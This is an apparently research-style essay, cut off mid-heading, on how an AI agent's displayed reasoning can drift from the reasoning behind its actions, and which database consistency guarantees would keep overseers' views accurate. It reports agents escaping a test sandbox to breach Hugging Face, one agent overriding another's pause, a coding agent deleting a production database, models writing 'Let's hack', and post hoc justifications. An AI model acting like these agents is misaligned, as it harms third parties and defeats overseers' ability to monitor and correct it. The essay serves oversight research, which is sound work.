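# What consistency guarantees an overseer needs between an agent's displayed reasoning and its actions

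## An agent, its reasoning and the overseer who reads it

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in repeated steps. In each step, it generates reasoning, calls a tool such as a shell command or a web search, and receives the result. Companies let agents edit code and manage servers, where a wrong command can do damage in seconds, so an overseer, either a person or a monitoring program, reads the reasoning to judge the agent's actions or stop them.

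An overseer relies on the reasoning displayed beside an action being the reasoning that led up to it. This is nearly always true with the simplest agents, but it stops being true when an agent keeps reasoning while its actions run, or when the text reaches the overseer late, in part or out of order. Databases spread across many machines have a similar problem with late and reordered updates, and their engineers have worked out exact rules, called consistency models, for what a reader may see. It is much less settled which rules of this kind an overseer needs and how much delay they add.

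### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the agent loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model assembles a prompt from the instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then returns either a final message or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. If the user asks for an architecture diagram to be added to a README file, the first round might add a piece of reasoning, a command that prints the file, and the file's contents to the prompt. The cycle can go on for hundreds of calls before the model answers the user.

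Codex begins each new prompt with the previous one, unchanged. It does this to save computation, but it also means that everything the model had to go on when it made its tenth call, for example, appears above that call. When the conversation grows too long for the model's context window (the most text it can handle at once), Codex replaces the prompt with a shorter list of items, one of which is encrypted. The text above a call is then no longer what the model had to go on.

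A model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text it generates as its reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* why it is worth reading. Developers train reasoning models to reason at length before acting, but mostly reward them for the final result, so a trace can contain things that training discourages in the visible output, such as an intention to cheat. Models that exploit flaws in their tasks often write openly in the trace that they intend to do so ("Let's hack"). A chain-of-thought monitor is a program that reads the trace and flags suspicious cases, which a developer can block or investigate. Researchers also read traces to look for early signs of bad goals and to find out whether a test was broken or the model had recognised it as a test.

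There is decent evidence that reading an agent's reasoning works better than watching its behaviour alone. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) covers 13 evaluations across 24 test environments. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the reasoning did substantially better than one that saw only actions and final outputs.

A failure in July 2026 illustrates the same point. OpenAI models being tested for their hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. One agent wrote that it was attacking a third party with a leaked credential, "potentially outside intended scope". According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no monitor read this because the company did not run its trace monitors on those evaluations. The company says its current monitors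 would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, but it had by then improved them using what it learned from the investigation, so that estimate may be too favorable. OpenAI now requires trace monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or evaluation. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

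The traces may be getting less useful. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI's disclosure of "a substantial decrease" in monitorability for its GPT-6 Astra model, and reports that Google DeepMind finds Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models. The paper lists five conditions on which monitoring depends: the trace must exist and be necessary for complex reasoning, people must be able to read it, it must reflect the actual computation, the monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and reading the trace must add something to watching the actions. None of these concerns timing, so a trace could meet all five and still mislead an overseer who sees the wrong piece of it next to an action.

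Overseers often don't see the trace itself, either. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of access: the model's internal computation, the raw trace, a processed version such as a summary, and an explanation written for the user. Each step away from the computation can lose information or add distortion, and a summary may well drop hesitations and self-corrections. Access also depends on the provider. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic's interface can return the raw trace, a summary, or only a cryptographic signature, that OpenAI exposes summaries only, and that Google shows the full thinking in its console but only a signature to programs that call the model. "Displayed reasoning" here means whatever part or version of the trace the overseer sees.

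### When the agent keeps reasoning while it acts

In the plain loop, the model reasons, acts, then waits while the tool runs. Some newer systems fill the wait, or let the model think and answer at the same time, as in *Asynchronous Reasoning* (Yakushev, Babina and colleagues, 2025). The consequence for an overseer is clearest in *Second Thought* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026), where extra lines of reasoning start as soon as the main reasoning ends and continue while the tool runs. This extra reasoning comes too late to change the current action and can only inform the next one.

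Suppose an operator tells a cloud agent to free some disk space. A snapshot is a saved copy of a disk, and the agent finds one, S. It writes two trace entries:

- r1: "snapshot S is old"
- r2: "delete S"

It then issues action a1, the deletion. Meanwhile its reasoning continues, and it writes a third entry:

- r3: "S is the last backup, keep it"

The overseer's screen is small, or the connection is slow, and it shows only r3 next to a1.

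The agent planned to delete S because it was old, without checking whether other backups existed, and realised too late that S was the last one. But anyone looking at that screen would be alarmed, because the agent seems to have recognised the last backup, decided to keep it, and deleted it anyway, which looks like sabotage. A more charitable overseer might suppose that the agent chose correctly and the deletion tool misfired. An overseer who mistakes the cause may choose the wrong repair. Sabotage calls for withdrawing the model and a misfire calls for debugging the tool, whereas the agent's actual error calls for making deletions wait for a check.

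The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records one such deletion, in which a coding agent misinterpreted a routine task and wiped out a rental-management platform's data, causing a 30-hour outage. An overseer who needs thirty minutes to assess an alert could not have stopped a deletion that took nine seconds. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* covers the agent's own account of the incident. The agent wrote that account after the deletion, so the model could not have used any of its text when it issued the deletion. A reader who takes the account for the agent's reasons at the time makes the same mistake as the overseer who reads r3 beside a1.

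### Basis and view

Two sets make the mistake precise. The basis of an action, B(a), contains the trace entries that were in the model's context when it generated action a. The overseer's view, V(t), contains the trace entries that the overseer has been able to read by time t. In the example

B(a1) = {r1, r2} and V(t) = {r3}.

The two sets share no entries. All the text on the screen is genuine and comes from the right agent and the right minute, but none of it could have contributed to the deletion.

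Strictly, the basis also includes inputs the model did not write, such as the operator's instruction and the list of snapshots. These can matter more than the trace. If the list gave S the wrong date, for example, the fault began in the list. *Retriever* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds the same restriction into a formal model of robot agents, whose planning and control modules run at different speeds. In this model, an action can depend only on observations that were already in the histories when its module sampled them. The world keeps changing while a module computes, so a newer camera image may exist without affecting the robot's movement.

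With the two sets in hand, an overseer looking at an action can ask three separate things.

1. Has the overseer seen the whole basis? In symbols, is B(a) a subset of V(t)?
2. Can the overseer tell which entries were the basis? For every entry on the screen, there has to be some way to know whether it belongs to B(a).
3. Is the view up to date? Staleness measures how far the view lags behind the agent, in entries or in seconds. A view that is two entries stale lacks the two newest entries of the trace.

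Staleness concerns only the newest end of the trace. The first question covers gaps further back, such as the missing r1 and r2. Nearly every combination of answers is possible, as different screens for the same deletion show. Each screen is drawn just after the agent finishes r3.

| Trace entries shown beside a1 | Whole basis seen? | Basis identifiable? | Up to date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| r3 | No | No | Yes |
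| r3, marked as outside the basis | No | Yes | Yes |
| r1, r2 and r3, with no marks | Yes | No | Yes |
| r1 and r2, marked as the basis | Yes | Yes | No, one entry behind |
| r1, r2 and r3, with r1 and r2 marked as the basis | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The screen with the misleading r3 is up to date, so a faster connection alone would not have helped. A mark showing that r3 was outside the basis would have kept the overseer from accusing the agent of ignoring its own warning, though the overseer still wouldn't know why the agent deleted S. The unmarked list of all three entries is nearly as misleading as r3 alone, because a person reading down the list reaches "keep it" last and naturally takes it for the agent's final decision before it acted.

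A stale view can mislead in the opposite direction. In OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident, one agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on a shared message board and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead. An overseer whose view ended at the pause would have reported that the agent had refused, and that report would have matched what was on the screen.

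How much each question matters depends on what the overseer wants to do. To stop a1 before it takes effect, the overseer needs r3 as early as possible, because r3 contains the reason to stop. To explain a1 afterwards, the overseer needs r1 and r2, and r3 is at most a clue to what the agent overlooked.

### Working out what came first

An overseer needs to know the order of events to identify the basis for an action, and timestamps are a poor guide to that order. Suppose the reasoning log stamps r3 at 12:00:04, and the action log stamps a1 at 12:00:05 because the command took a moment to write out. A screen that sorts by time puts r3 before a1, which wrongly suggests that r3 was part of the basis for a1, even if both clocks are accurate.

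*Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) defines a way to order events without using clocks. An event is any occurrence worth recording, such as writing r1 or issuing a1, and a process is a sequence of events that happen one after another. The agent in the example has two processes, a reasoning stream and an action stream. After r2, the reasoning stream passes its text so far to the action stream, which generates a1 from it. A history is a record of these events and their order.

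Three rules define Lamport's "happened before" relation, written →. Within one process, an earlier event happened before a later one, so r1 → r2 → r3. Sending a message happened before receiving it, so the message between the two streams gives r2 → a1. The relation is also transitive, so r1 → r2 and r2 → a1 give r1 → a1. No chain of arrows leads from r3 to a1 or from a1 to r3. Lamport calls such events concurrent, regardless of their clock times, because neither could have affected the other. If the cloud provider's confirmation later reaches the reasoning stream and the agent writes r4, "S is gone", then both r3 and a1 happened before r4.

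The plain loop has only one process, so every pair of events has an order and sorting by time does no harm. Once there is a second stream, timestamps are not enough. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) uses a standard device, the vector clock, which attaches to each event a count of the events from each process that lie in its causal past. If the example counts only trace entries, a1 carries a 2 for the reasoning stream. The third entry, r3, is therefore outside a1's causal past, and a program can mark it that way on the overseer's screen without interpreting its text.

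The arrow means that one event could have affected another, which is a weaker claim than saying the first was in the second's basis. If the agent had shortened its context between r1 and a1, r1 would still have happened before a1 but might no longer have been available to the model. The overseer can therefore use happened-before to rule out r3 with certainty, but needs a log of the context's contents at the moment of the call to confirm r1.

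Such logs have to exist before anything goes wrong. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found 88 works on auditing how agents used their stored information and described the work as shallow. If a system kept no trail from records to actions, an auditor can only do "after-the-fact guessing". *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), another survey, recommends recording more than the order of events, for instance which evidence supported or contradicted a claim and which inputs influenced the arguments of a tool call. For a1, that would mean recording a link from the age of S to the choice of S for deletion.

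Order and context logs concern the record's consistency, meaning whether it correctly shows which text preceded which action. Even a perfectly ordered record doesn't establish whether that text determined the action. That is a question of faithfulness, which Li and colleagues treat as a relation between the trace and the model's internal computation.

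## How displayed reasoning separates from the reasoning behind an action

In the plain agent loop, an overseer can usually find the reasoning behind an action by scrolling up. That stops working once reasoning and action overlap. Developers have a strong incentive to overlap them, since a model can reason for minutes before acting. They do this in several ways, which leave different gaps between the displayed reasoning and the reasoning behind an action. The provider's choice of what to display can create another gap.

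### Thinking and answering at the same time

AsyncReasoning, a system by Yakushev and colleagues, lets an ordinary reasoning model write its private thoughts and its public answer at the same time, without retraining. A thinker stream extends the thoughts and a writer stream extends the answer, both using the same stored text but in different orders. The writer's context has the prompt first, then the thoughts, then the answer, as though the model had finished thinking and begun to reply. The thinker's context puts the answer before the thoughts, as though the answer came from an earlier turn of the conversation.

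The trick depends on how these models represent order. A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models mark a token's place by rotating its internal vectors through an angle proportional to its position. These angles affect how much one token influences another only through the difference between them, so the program can leave the stored text where it is and rotate only the newest token. Suppose the thoughts are 300 tokens long and the answer 100. The program places the newest answer token 399 positions after the first thought token and 99 after the first answer token. At the same time, it places the newest thought token 399 positions after the first answer token and 299 after the first thought token.

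Each word of the answer is still based on a definite set of inputs: the prompt, the earlier words of the answer, and whatever thoughts existed at that moment. But a transcript that prints all the thoughts and then the whole answer hides which thoughts existed when each word was written. The opening sentence of the answer seems to rest on the entire trace, when the model had perhaps written only the first few lines of it. The paper also describes the thinker's context inconsistently. The main text includes the answer in it, while an appendix lists only the prompt and the thoughts. An overseer would draw opposite conclusions from the two about whether the agent had taken its own answer into account before thinking further.

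To stop the writer from answering before the thinker has done enough reasoning, the program interrupts the thinker at the end of every paragraph, or after 20 thinking tokens if that comes sooner. It inserts a question asking whether the current thoughts are enough to write the next paragraph or formula, then pauses the writer unless the model gives "yes" a higher probability than "no" as the next token. The program then hides the question from the model so that it doesn't disturb later thoughts. The decision to continue therefore depends on text that doesn't appear in the trace, including how the question is worded. When the researchers asked whether to pause instead, the model paused more often, which suggests that it is biased towards "yes" whatever the question.

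Sometimes the model answers before its reasoning has got far enough. On a set of 500 maths problems, the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) gave a wrong answer this way in 31% of cases. Models with 4 billion parameters or more never did, though they occasionally stalled and gave no answer. The reasoning may still reach the right result after a premature answer, and a reader of the finished trace would then wonder why the agent ignored its own solution.

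The researchers measured delay as the seconds of silence a listener would hear while a speech program read the answer aloud. On AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition, AsyncReasoning cut the delay for Qwen3-32B from 32 minutes to 8, while accuracy fell from 53% to 49%. The delay fell from 30 minutes to 5 seconds for Qwen3-30B-A3B (accuracy fell from 67% to 62%) and from about five and a half minutes to just under three for GPT-OSS-120B (accuracy fell from 77% to 66%). These reductions vary too much for the abstract's figure of "up to" 12 times to summarize them well.

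Pausing can also help with safety. In a test on 200 harmful requests, the researchers told the thinker to check that each request was safe before the writer began. About one attack in 200 succeeded, compared with none when the model finished all its safety reasoning first, but the median delay was 35 seconds instead of 45.

*LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) generalises the idea. In its system, AsyncLLM, a developer can define any number of streams. Each stream writes to its own block of the model's memory and reads the other blocks the developer lists, in the order listed.

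If the streams take turns, reading several blocks is mathematically the same as reading one long text. But if two streams write at the same time while reading each other, the researchers point out, the resulting memory matches no sequential run of the model. For example, stream X might write x1 and then x2 while stream Y writes y1 and then y2, in step. At the first step, neither stream can use the other's token because neither token exists yet. At the second step, x2 and y2 each draw on both x1 and y1. In a sequential run, every token draws on everything before it, so either y1 would have drawn on x1 or x1 would have drawn on y1, and neither happened here.

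So any transcript that prints two such streams as one text implies at least one influence that never existed. Lamport's happened-before relation can represent the run's history accurately, because it treats x1 and y1 as concurrent and puts both before x2 and y2.

A sentence in a running summary may not correspond to any single state of the reasoning trace. In one of the paper's examples, one stream reasons in the background while another writes summaries for the user, starting whenever the reasoning stream completes a paragraph. The summary stream reads the reasoning live as it continues, so the first words of a summary may rest on three paragraphs of reasoning and its last words on four.

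Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues warn that an agent of this kind may take a harmful action before slower reasoning or monitoring can intervene. They also tested a monitor that read the live logs of running software and looked for faults such as memory leaks. Across 34 tasks, it got 56% right after an average of 55% of the events, while an agent that read everything before answering got 62% right. The monitor had been instructed to stick to resource problems. Without that instruction, the model spent so long on unrelated oddities that it fell behind the live logs, and its accuracy dropped below 10%. A program that reads an agent's trace could presumably fall behind in the same way, however fast its connection.

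### Reasoning while the tool runs

Second Thought, a system by Sun and colleagues, runs four branches of extra reasoning alongside the tool. All four start from the same context, but each has different instructions. One checks the plan's assumptions, another recalls constraints from earlier in the task, a third rehearses responses to likely results, and the fourth proposes alternatives. Each branch writes thoughts of at most 25 words that don't depend on one another, so the program can stop it at any point and lose only the unfinished thought. When the tool's result arrives, the program stops all four branches, keeps up to five thoughts from each, and appends them to the tool's message.

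None of this text can affect the current action, so the action's basis is easy to state. But the text can mislead readers because the transcript places it after the tool's result, although the model wrote it before any branch had the result. Suppose the rehearsal thought "if the search finds nothing, look the symbol up instead" appears beneath a search that found nothing. A reader will mistake this forecast for a reaction to the failure. Similarly, a note from the checking branch that the agent had assumed which test framework the project uses looks like hindsight, but the model wrote it before the outcome was known.

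This difference matters in practice to an overseer. In the snapshot example, a checking branch might produce an entry like "S is the last backup", and if the deletion were slow, the warning would exist while there was still time to cancel. Second Thought cannot pass the warning on in time because the program holds the thoughts until the tool has finished.

Developers still have reasons to adopt the design. Sun and colleagues tried it on nine combinations of model and benchmark, and agents needed fewer rounds in all nine. Success rates rose significantly in two, by 12.4 and 10.2 percentage points, and did not fall significantly in any.

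### Starting the call before the reasoning ends

Speculative execution runs an action before the agent has chosen it. *ETA* (Mitra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier systems that work like this. Once the model has produced the first token of its reasoning, a control program copies the context, forces the copy to write a tool call, and runs that call if the copy is confident enough. The model keeps reasoning in the meantime, and when it issues its own call, the program compares the two. If the tool and every argument match, the model gets the result immediately. Otherwise the program discards the result and runs the model's call.

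This saves little when the tools are quick. In the researchers' main test, tools took only 4.1% of the running time, while reasoning that continued after the result was ready took 38.9%. ETA shortens that reasoning. It repeats the forced guess about every 50 tokens and waits for several conditions to hold together:

- Three guesses in a row are identical, and they match the call already running.
- A separate probe gives at least a 90% probability that the model would call a tool at all, as opposed to replying to the user.
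- The tool has finished.

The program then stops the reasoning at the end of a sentence, and the model writes its call from the reasoning so far. On airline and retail customer-service tasks, agents ran 1.33 times as fast as with the strongest earlier system, and their actions were not measurably less accurate. The reasoning that ETA cut short averaged 307 tokens, compared with 708 tokens per turn in the earlier system, partly because ETA tends to cut turns on which the model decides early.

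The model bases its own call on the shortened reasoning, all of which appears in the full trace. The call that actually ran may be based on much less, because the program can generate it from the trace's opening words. Most of the deliberation printed above the call may therefore have been written after the tool started, too late for a monitor reading it to stop the call. For tools that change something, ETA runs the early call on an isolated copy of the environment and keeps the changes only if the model's own call matches. The real environment then changes only after the model has reasoned and chosen, which is the order an overseer would assume from the trace.

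Isolation doesn't bring back the reasoning that ETA prevented. The researchers replayed recorded runs and found that the guess at the proposed cut matched the call that the full reasoning produced 91.7% of the time. In roughly one case in twelve, the rest of the reasoning led to a different call. If ETA cuts off a thought that would have saved a backup, no log can recover it, because the model never wrote it.

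Some actions also have no accompanying reasoning. In the full test, the program rejected 31% of the calls it had started early, because the model made either a different call or none. In one conversation, a customer wanted to exchange a bookshelf for a camera. The program sent a request using a guessed order number that didn't exist. Later it started a transfer to a human agent, but the model replied to the customer instead. The model never receives the results of such calls, so an overseer who reads only the trace can't tell that they ran.

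*AOSPEC* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes AOSpec, a system that predicts an agent's commands and their outputs. While a slow command runs, a small model drafts up to five possible outputs, and the agent starts reasoning from each one as though it were real. When the real output arrives, the system keeps only a continuation whose draft matches it byte for byte and deletes the others. AOSpec also runs predicted commands in isolated copies of the file system. It reuses a result only if the agent issues exactly that command and the file system is still at the version that was copied. In replays of recorded runs, AOSpec cut total time by 11.8% when text generation was slow and by 32.5% when it was very fast.

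Somebody who reads the record afterwards finds the same single line of reasoning the agent would have produced by waiting at every step, but a live reader could find five. One continuation responds to a successful build and another to a failed one, and most of them concern events that never happen. If a display merges them, the agent will look confused or dishonest when it was only preparing for different outcomes. An overseer has to choose between early text that may turn out not to apply and settled text that arrives only with the real output.

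AOSpec isolates only files, and actions whose effects it can't contain have to run normally. Deleting a snapshot held by a cloud provider would be one such action.

### Fast parts and slow parts

In the systems above, the environment mostly stays the same while the model reasons. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) defines a real-time environment as one that changes while the agent reasons, and where each action takes effect as soon as the agent produces it. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) built three games of this kind, in which the agent crosses a busy road, steers a snake towards apples that soon vanish, or cooks with a partner. The game advances after a fixed number of tokens, even if the agent hasn't finished reasoning. If the agent has no move ready, the game uses a default, such as continuing straight.

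The researchers' own agent, AgileThinker, runs two models side by side. A planner reasons at length about a fixed snapshot of the game. Near the end of each step, a faster model picks the move, using the latest snapshot and whatever the planner has written so far. When the researchers cut the time per step from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, the score of a planner working alone fell from 0.92 to 0.05 out of 1, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.90 to 0.58.

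An AgileThinker move is therefore based on a new observation and a half-finished plan for an older one. An overseer who follows only the planner's text, which is longer and more readable, sees reasoning about an outdated observation and misses the output that selected the move. A default move doesn't depend on the planner's text at all. In one game of Snake, a planner working alone was still reasoning at step 3 about the step 1 board, and had correctly worked out that the nearest apple was a trap. The snake went left only because left was the default, but if a screen showed the move beside the planner's text, the text would look like the reason for it.

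AsyncLLM agents divide the work similarly when they play the shooting game Doom. A background stream produces a plan such as "turn right until you are aiming at the rightmost enemy", and a fast routine converts it into actions frame by frame.

The gap between reasoning and action can be even wider in robots. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a planning model runs only when something calls for a new plan, a skill model runs twice a second, and a controller runs 200 times a second. The controller therefore relies on each skill model output for about 100 runs. By the last of these, the robot is acting on camera images at least half a second old and a plan that may be much older. The researchers' framework, Retriever, requires developers to declare which version of its input each module uses, such as the latest available. Developers can then replay a run exactly if they logged the inputs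 each module used, when it ran and released its results, and any random outputs.

### What reaches the screen

Displayed reasoning can mislead even when an agent strictly alternates between reasoning and acting. Anthropic's developer page *Extended thinking* explains that the company's interface summarises the reasoning of Claude 4 models. A different model writes the summary, and the model doing the thinking never receives it. Taken literally, this means that no sentence of the summary can belong to B(a) for any action, so an overseer who sees only summaries sees none of the text in the basis.

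A summary can still be useful, because its content comes from the trace, but the overseer has to know which trace entries each sentence covers. A summary of all three entries in the snapshot example might read "considered deleting S, an old snapshot and the last backup". Everything in that sentence comes from the trace, but it implies that, before deleting S, the agent knew it was the last backup.

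*Beyond Training* lists a setting of Anthropic's interface that returns the raw trace, but according to Anthropic's own page, developers who need the full reasoning of Claude 4 models have to contact the sales team. An older version of Anthropic's *Extended thinking* adds that the first few lines of the displayed text are more detailed than the rest, and that customers pay for the full reasoning, not the summary. The bill therefore indicates how much text the model generated, but not what the summary left out. An overseer who judged the whole trace by its detailed opening would overestimate how much of it they were seeing.

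According to Anthropic's platform documentation, the interface for Claude 5 and later models omits the reasoning text unless the developer asks for a summary. An overseer who keeps this default sees the agent's actions without any reasoning text, and can't conclude from its absence that the agent acted without thinking.

A display can also contain reasons that a model wrote to fit an action already taken. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) had groups of agents, usually 12, sort security alerts. All the agents ran the small language model Llama-3.1-8B. They met in pairs, and each one chose to escalate or dismiss an alert and gave a one-sentence reason, which in some runs went into its partner's memory. The experimenters' program drew the actual action at random from the model's probabilities for the two options, so an agent with a 60% probability of dismissing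 an alert could write that choice and a reason for it, yet escalate the alert. When that happened, the program discarded the reason, and in the runs with visible reasons it asked the model for a new one that fit the action.

In those runs the agents made 92,874 decisions, and the drawn action contradicted the written reason in 27.2% of them. The model supplied a new reason for 11.0% of all decisions, 16.2% ended up with no reason, and about 73% kept the original. So roughly one in eight of the reasons that partners read was a replacement, and a replacement looks just like an original. Magistrali and Shani themselves describe the replacements as post hoc justifications.

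The original reasons are also somewhat suspect, because the prompt asked for the answer first, so the model produced the probabilities behind the action before writing the reason. The rates shouldn't be applied to ordinary agents, because the contradictions come from this experiment's practice of drawing the action separately. But any system that rewrites explanations until they agree with what the agent did will have the same defect, and the agreement will make its display look more trustworthy than one that leaves the contradictions in.

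### Five faults

For the overseer, these gaps amount to five faults. Only staleness concerns speed, and one system can have several faults at once. The table's last column shows which of the overseer's three questions about an action each fault affects.

| Fault | What the overseer sees | A design that produces it | What it undermines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale | Text that lags behind the agent | AgileThinker, when the screen follows only the planner | Being up to date |
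| Later than the action | Text the model wrote once the action was already settled | Second Thought's branches, shown beside the call they followed; replacement reasons in the alert-sorting experiment | Identifying the basis |
| Reordered | Genuine text in an order other than the order of generation | AsyncReasoning, when the transcript prints all the thoughts before the answer | Identifying the basis |
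| Missing | A gap, often with nothing to mark it | AsyncReasoning's hidden yes/no question; reasoning that the provider omits | Seeing the whole basis |
| Mixed from several versions | Text from different states of the run, joined as if it came from one | AOSpec's provisional continuations, read live; AsyncLLM's running summary | Identifying the basis |

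## What database consistency models would promise an overseer

Database engineers have dealt with most of these faults for decades. A large database keeps several copies of its data, called replicas, on different machines, so that it survives breakdowns and readers can use a nearby copy. Updates reach the replicas at different times and sometimes in different orders, so two people who look up the same record may see different versions of it. A consistency model limits those differences.

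Database consistency models can be applied to agents by treating the reasoning trace and the action log as data that the agent writes and the overseer reads. The database results are well established, but nobody seems to have published an application of them to the link between an agent's reasoning and its actions. The closest work applies them to memory shared by several agents and to approvals.

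### The agent's record as replicated data

In the snapshot example, the reasoning stream writes r1, r2 and r3. The action stream reads r1 and r2, then writes a1, the log entry for the deletion. Each refresh of the overseer's screen is a read from one of the replicas. The overseer's view V(t) now includes entries from the action log as well as the trace.

Viotti and Vukolić (2015), in *Consistency in Non-Transactional Distributed Storage Systems*, survey more than 50 models and define many of them with a handful of relations between operations:

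- Session order (so) links each operation of a process to that process's later ones.
- Visibility (vis) links a write to every operation that could take it into account.
- Happens-before (hb) contains every chain of these links, or in symbols hb = (so ∪ vis)⁺.
- Arbitration (ar) puts all the operations in a single order, including pairs that no chain connects, such as r3 and a1.

Happens-before is Lamport's relation with reads in place of messages. The link r2 → a1 exists because the action stream read r2 before it wrote a1. If the system never records that read, a database has no basis for keeping r2 before a1.

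A history satisfies a model if some choice of vis and ar explains what every read returned and meets the model's conditions. In its guide *Consistency Models*, Jepsen, a group that checks distributed systems for violations of these rules, defines a stronger model as one that accepts fewer histories. In the example, once the agent has written all four entries, a refresh with no guarantees could return any of 16 sets of entries, from none to all four. Each model rules out some of the 16, which gives a rough way to compare them.

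### Eventual consistency and the session guarantees

Under eventual consistency, the replicas come to agree if the writes stop. Formally, for each write and each reader, only finitely many reads that start after the write finishes can miss it. That number could be a million, and the entries can arrive in any order. All 16 sets remain possible, including r3 with a1, the screen that made the agent look like a saboteur. The guarantee mostly helps someone who reads the record much later, though even they can't tell from the screen whether everything has arrived.

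*Session Guarantees for Weakly Consistent Replicated Data*, by Terry, Demers and colleagues, proposes four guarantees for people whose portable computers are only sometimes connected. Each guarantee applies to a session, meaning the sequence of reads and writes that one application makes. They address problems like one on an earlier system, where users' new passwords were occasionally rejected because the login program had contacted a server that the change hadn't reached.

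- **Monotonic reads.** Later reads include every write that earlier reads reflected, so V(s) ⊆ V(t) whenever s comes before t. Once the overseer has seen r2, no refresh can make it disappear.
- **Read your writes.** A session's reads include its own earlier writes. This does nothing for an overseer who only reads, but an overseer who adds a note to the record, such as "a1 under investigation", will find it there at the next refresh.
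- **Monotonic writes.** A replica that holds a write also holds the same session's earlier writes, in order. If r3 is in V(t), so are r1 and r2.
- **Writes follow reads.** A replica that holds a write also holds the writes its author had read beforehand, in order. If a1 is in V(t), so are r1 and r2.

The fourth guarantee matters most for explaining a1. It has two parts, which Terry and colleagues also offer separately. The ordering part keeps r2 above a1 in the list, and the propagation part ensures that no replica receives a1 without r2. Viotti and Vukolić's formula for this guarantee covers only the ordering. An overseer also needs the propagation part, because otherwise the screen could show a1 with nothing above it and add r1 and r2 only after the overseer has raised the alarm.

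Terry and colleagues enforce the guarantees with version vectors, which are lists of counts. Suppose the overseer has seen three trace entries and one action, so the session's vector is (3, 1). The main server fails, and a backup has received only two trace entries and one action, so its vector is (2, 1). The program that manages the session compares the vectors, rejects the backup because 2 is less than 3, and tries another server. If no server passes, it reports that it cannot provide the guarantee. That report would be very useful to an overseer, because a message that some reasoning is missing is much less likely to lead to a false accusation than an incomplete trace that looks complete.

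### PRAM and causal consistency

Under PRAM (pipelined RAM) consistency, every reader sees each process's writes in the order the process made them, but the order in which writes from different processes interleave isn't fixed. Viotti and Vukolić cite a proof that a system provides PRAM exactly when it provides monotonic reads, monotonic writes and read your writes.

For the agent, this means r1, r2 and r3 always appear in that order, while a1 can appear before, between or after them. Eight of the 16 sets remain possible. The overseer can no longer see only r3 and a1, but can still see a1 alone, or with r1 and without r2. The overseer might see the deletion first and "delete S" some seconds later, which would make the plan look like an excuse written after the deletion.

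In the plain agent loop, a single process writes everything, so PRAM already gives the overseer the complete order. A stronger model is useful only when there is a second stream. It also matters that developers register the two streams as separate processes. If they register them as one, session order will place r3 before or after a1 depending on which entry the logging program happened to write first, and the overseer will mistake the logging order for a fact about the agent.

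Causal consistency adds the links between processes. Its two conditions are hb ⊆ vis and hb ⊆ ar: whatever happened before an operation is visible to it, and precedes it in the list. A reader who sees a1 must therefore also see r1 and r2. Six sets remain, and a screen with all four entries can list them in two ways:

1. r1, r2, a1, r3
2. r1, r2, r3, a1

The first list gives the right impression. The second makes "keep it" look like the agent's last thought before it deleted S. Because r3 and a1 are concurrent, causal consistency allows both lists, and two overseers might see different ones. Causal consistency therefore solves the problem of the missing basis but not that of the misread warning, which still calls for a mark beside r3.

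*Consistent Global States of Distributed Systems* (Babaoğlu and Marzullo, 1993) describes how a monitor can enforce causal order on the notifications it receives. Each notification carries a vector clock, and the monitor holds it back until everything in its causal past has arrived. Suppose the monitor has shown only r1 when a1 arrives with the clock (2, 1). It then waits for the second trace entry, r2, before showing a1. The entry r3, with the clock (3, 0), must also wait for r2 but not for a1.

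Almeida (2024), in *A Framework for Consistency Models in Distributed Systems*, found that the classic axioms for PRAM and causal memory accept histories in which information would have to travel back in time. An agent's log with this defect might imply that r1 relied on the result of a1, even though a1 relied on r2, which the agent wrote after r1. Almeida excludes such loops with an extra axiom: if one event happened before another, the second cannot precede the first in the same process. A program that checks agents' logs should test for this, since a failure points to a broken recorder or tampering.

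### Bounded staleness

None of the models so far sets a deadline. Bounded staleness does, in one of two ways.

The first way is to set a time limit, Δ. If a write finishes at time t, every read that starts at t + Δ or later must include it. Say Δ is five seconds, and the agent finishes writing r1 at second 0, r2 at second 1, a1 at second 2 and r3 at second 3. A refresh at second 4 may return any of the 16 sets. A refresh at second 6 must include r1 and r2, and from second 8 every refresh must include all four writes. The misleading screen with only r3 and a1 could still appear at second 4, because a time limit alone does not impose an order.

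The second way limits the number of missing entries. The writes have an agreed order, and a read may miss at most the newest K − 1 of them. With K = 2 and the order r1, r2, a1, r3, a refresh may leave out r3 but nothing else. The overseer then always sees the reasons for the deletion but may not see the warning.

These two rules protect against very different things, so a supplier's promise of "bounded staleness" means little until the supplier states which one it is. Viotti and Vukolić also describe timed causal consistency, which combines causal order with a time limit. It suits an overseer well, because causal order ensures that an overseer who sees a1 can also see r1 and r2, and the time limit ensures that r3 appears soon after the agent writes it. Whether a system can keep to the limit depends on how quickly its messages arrive.

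### One order for every reader

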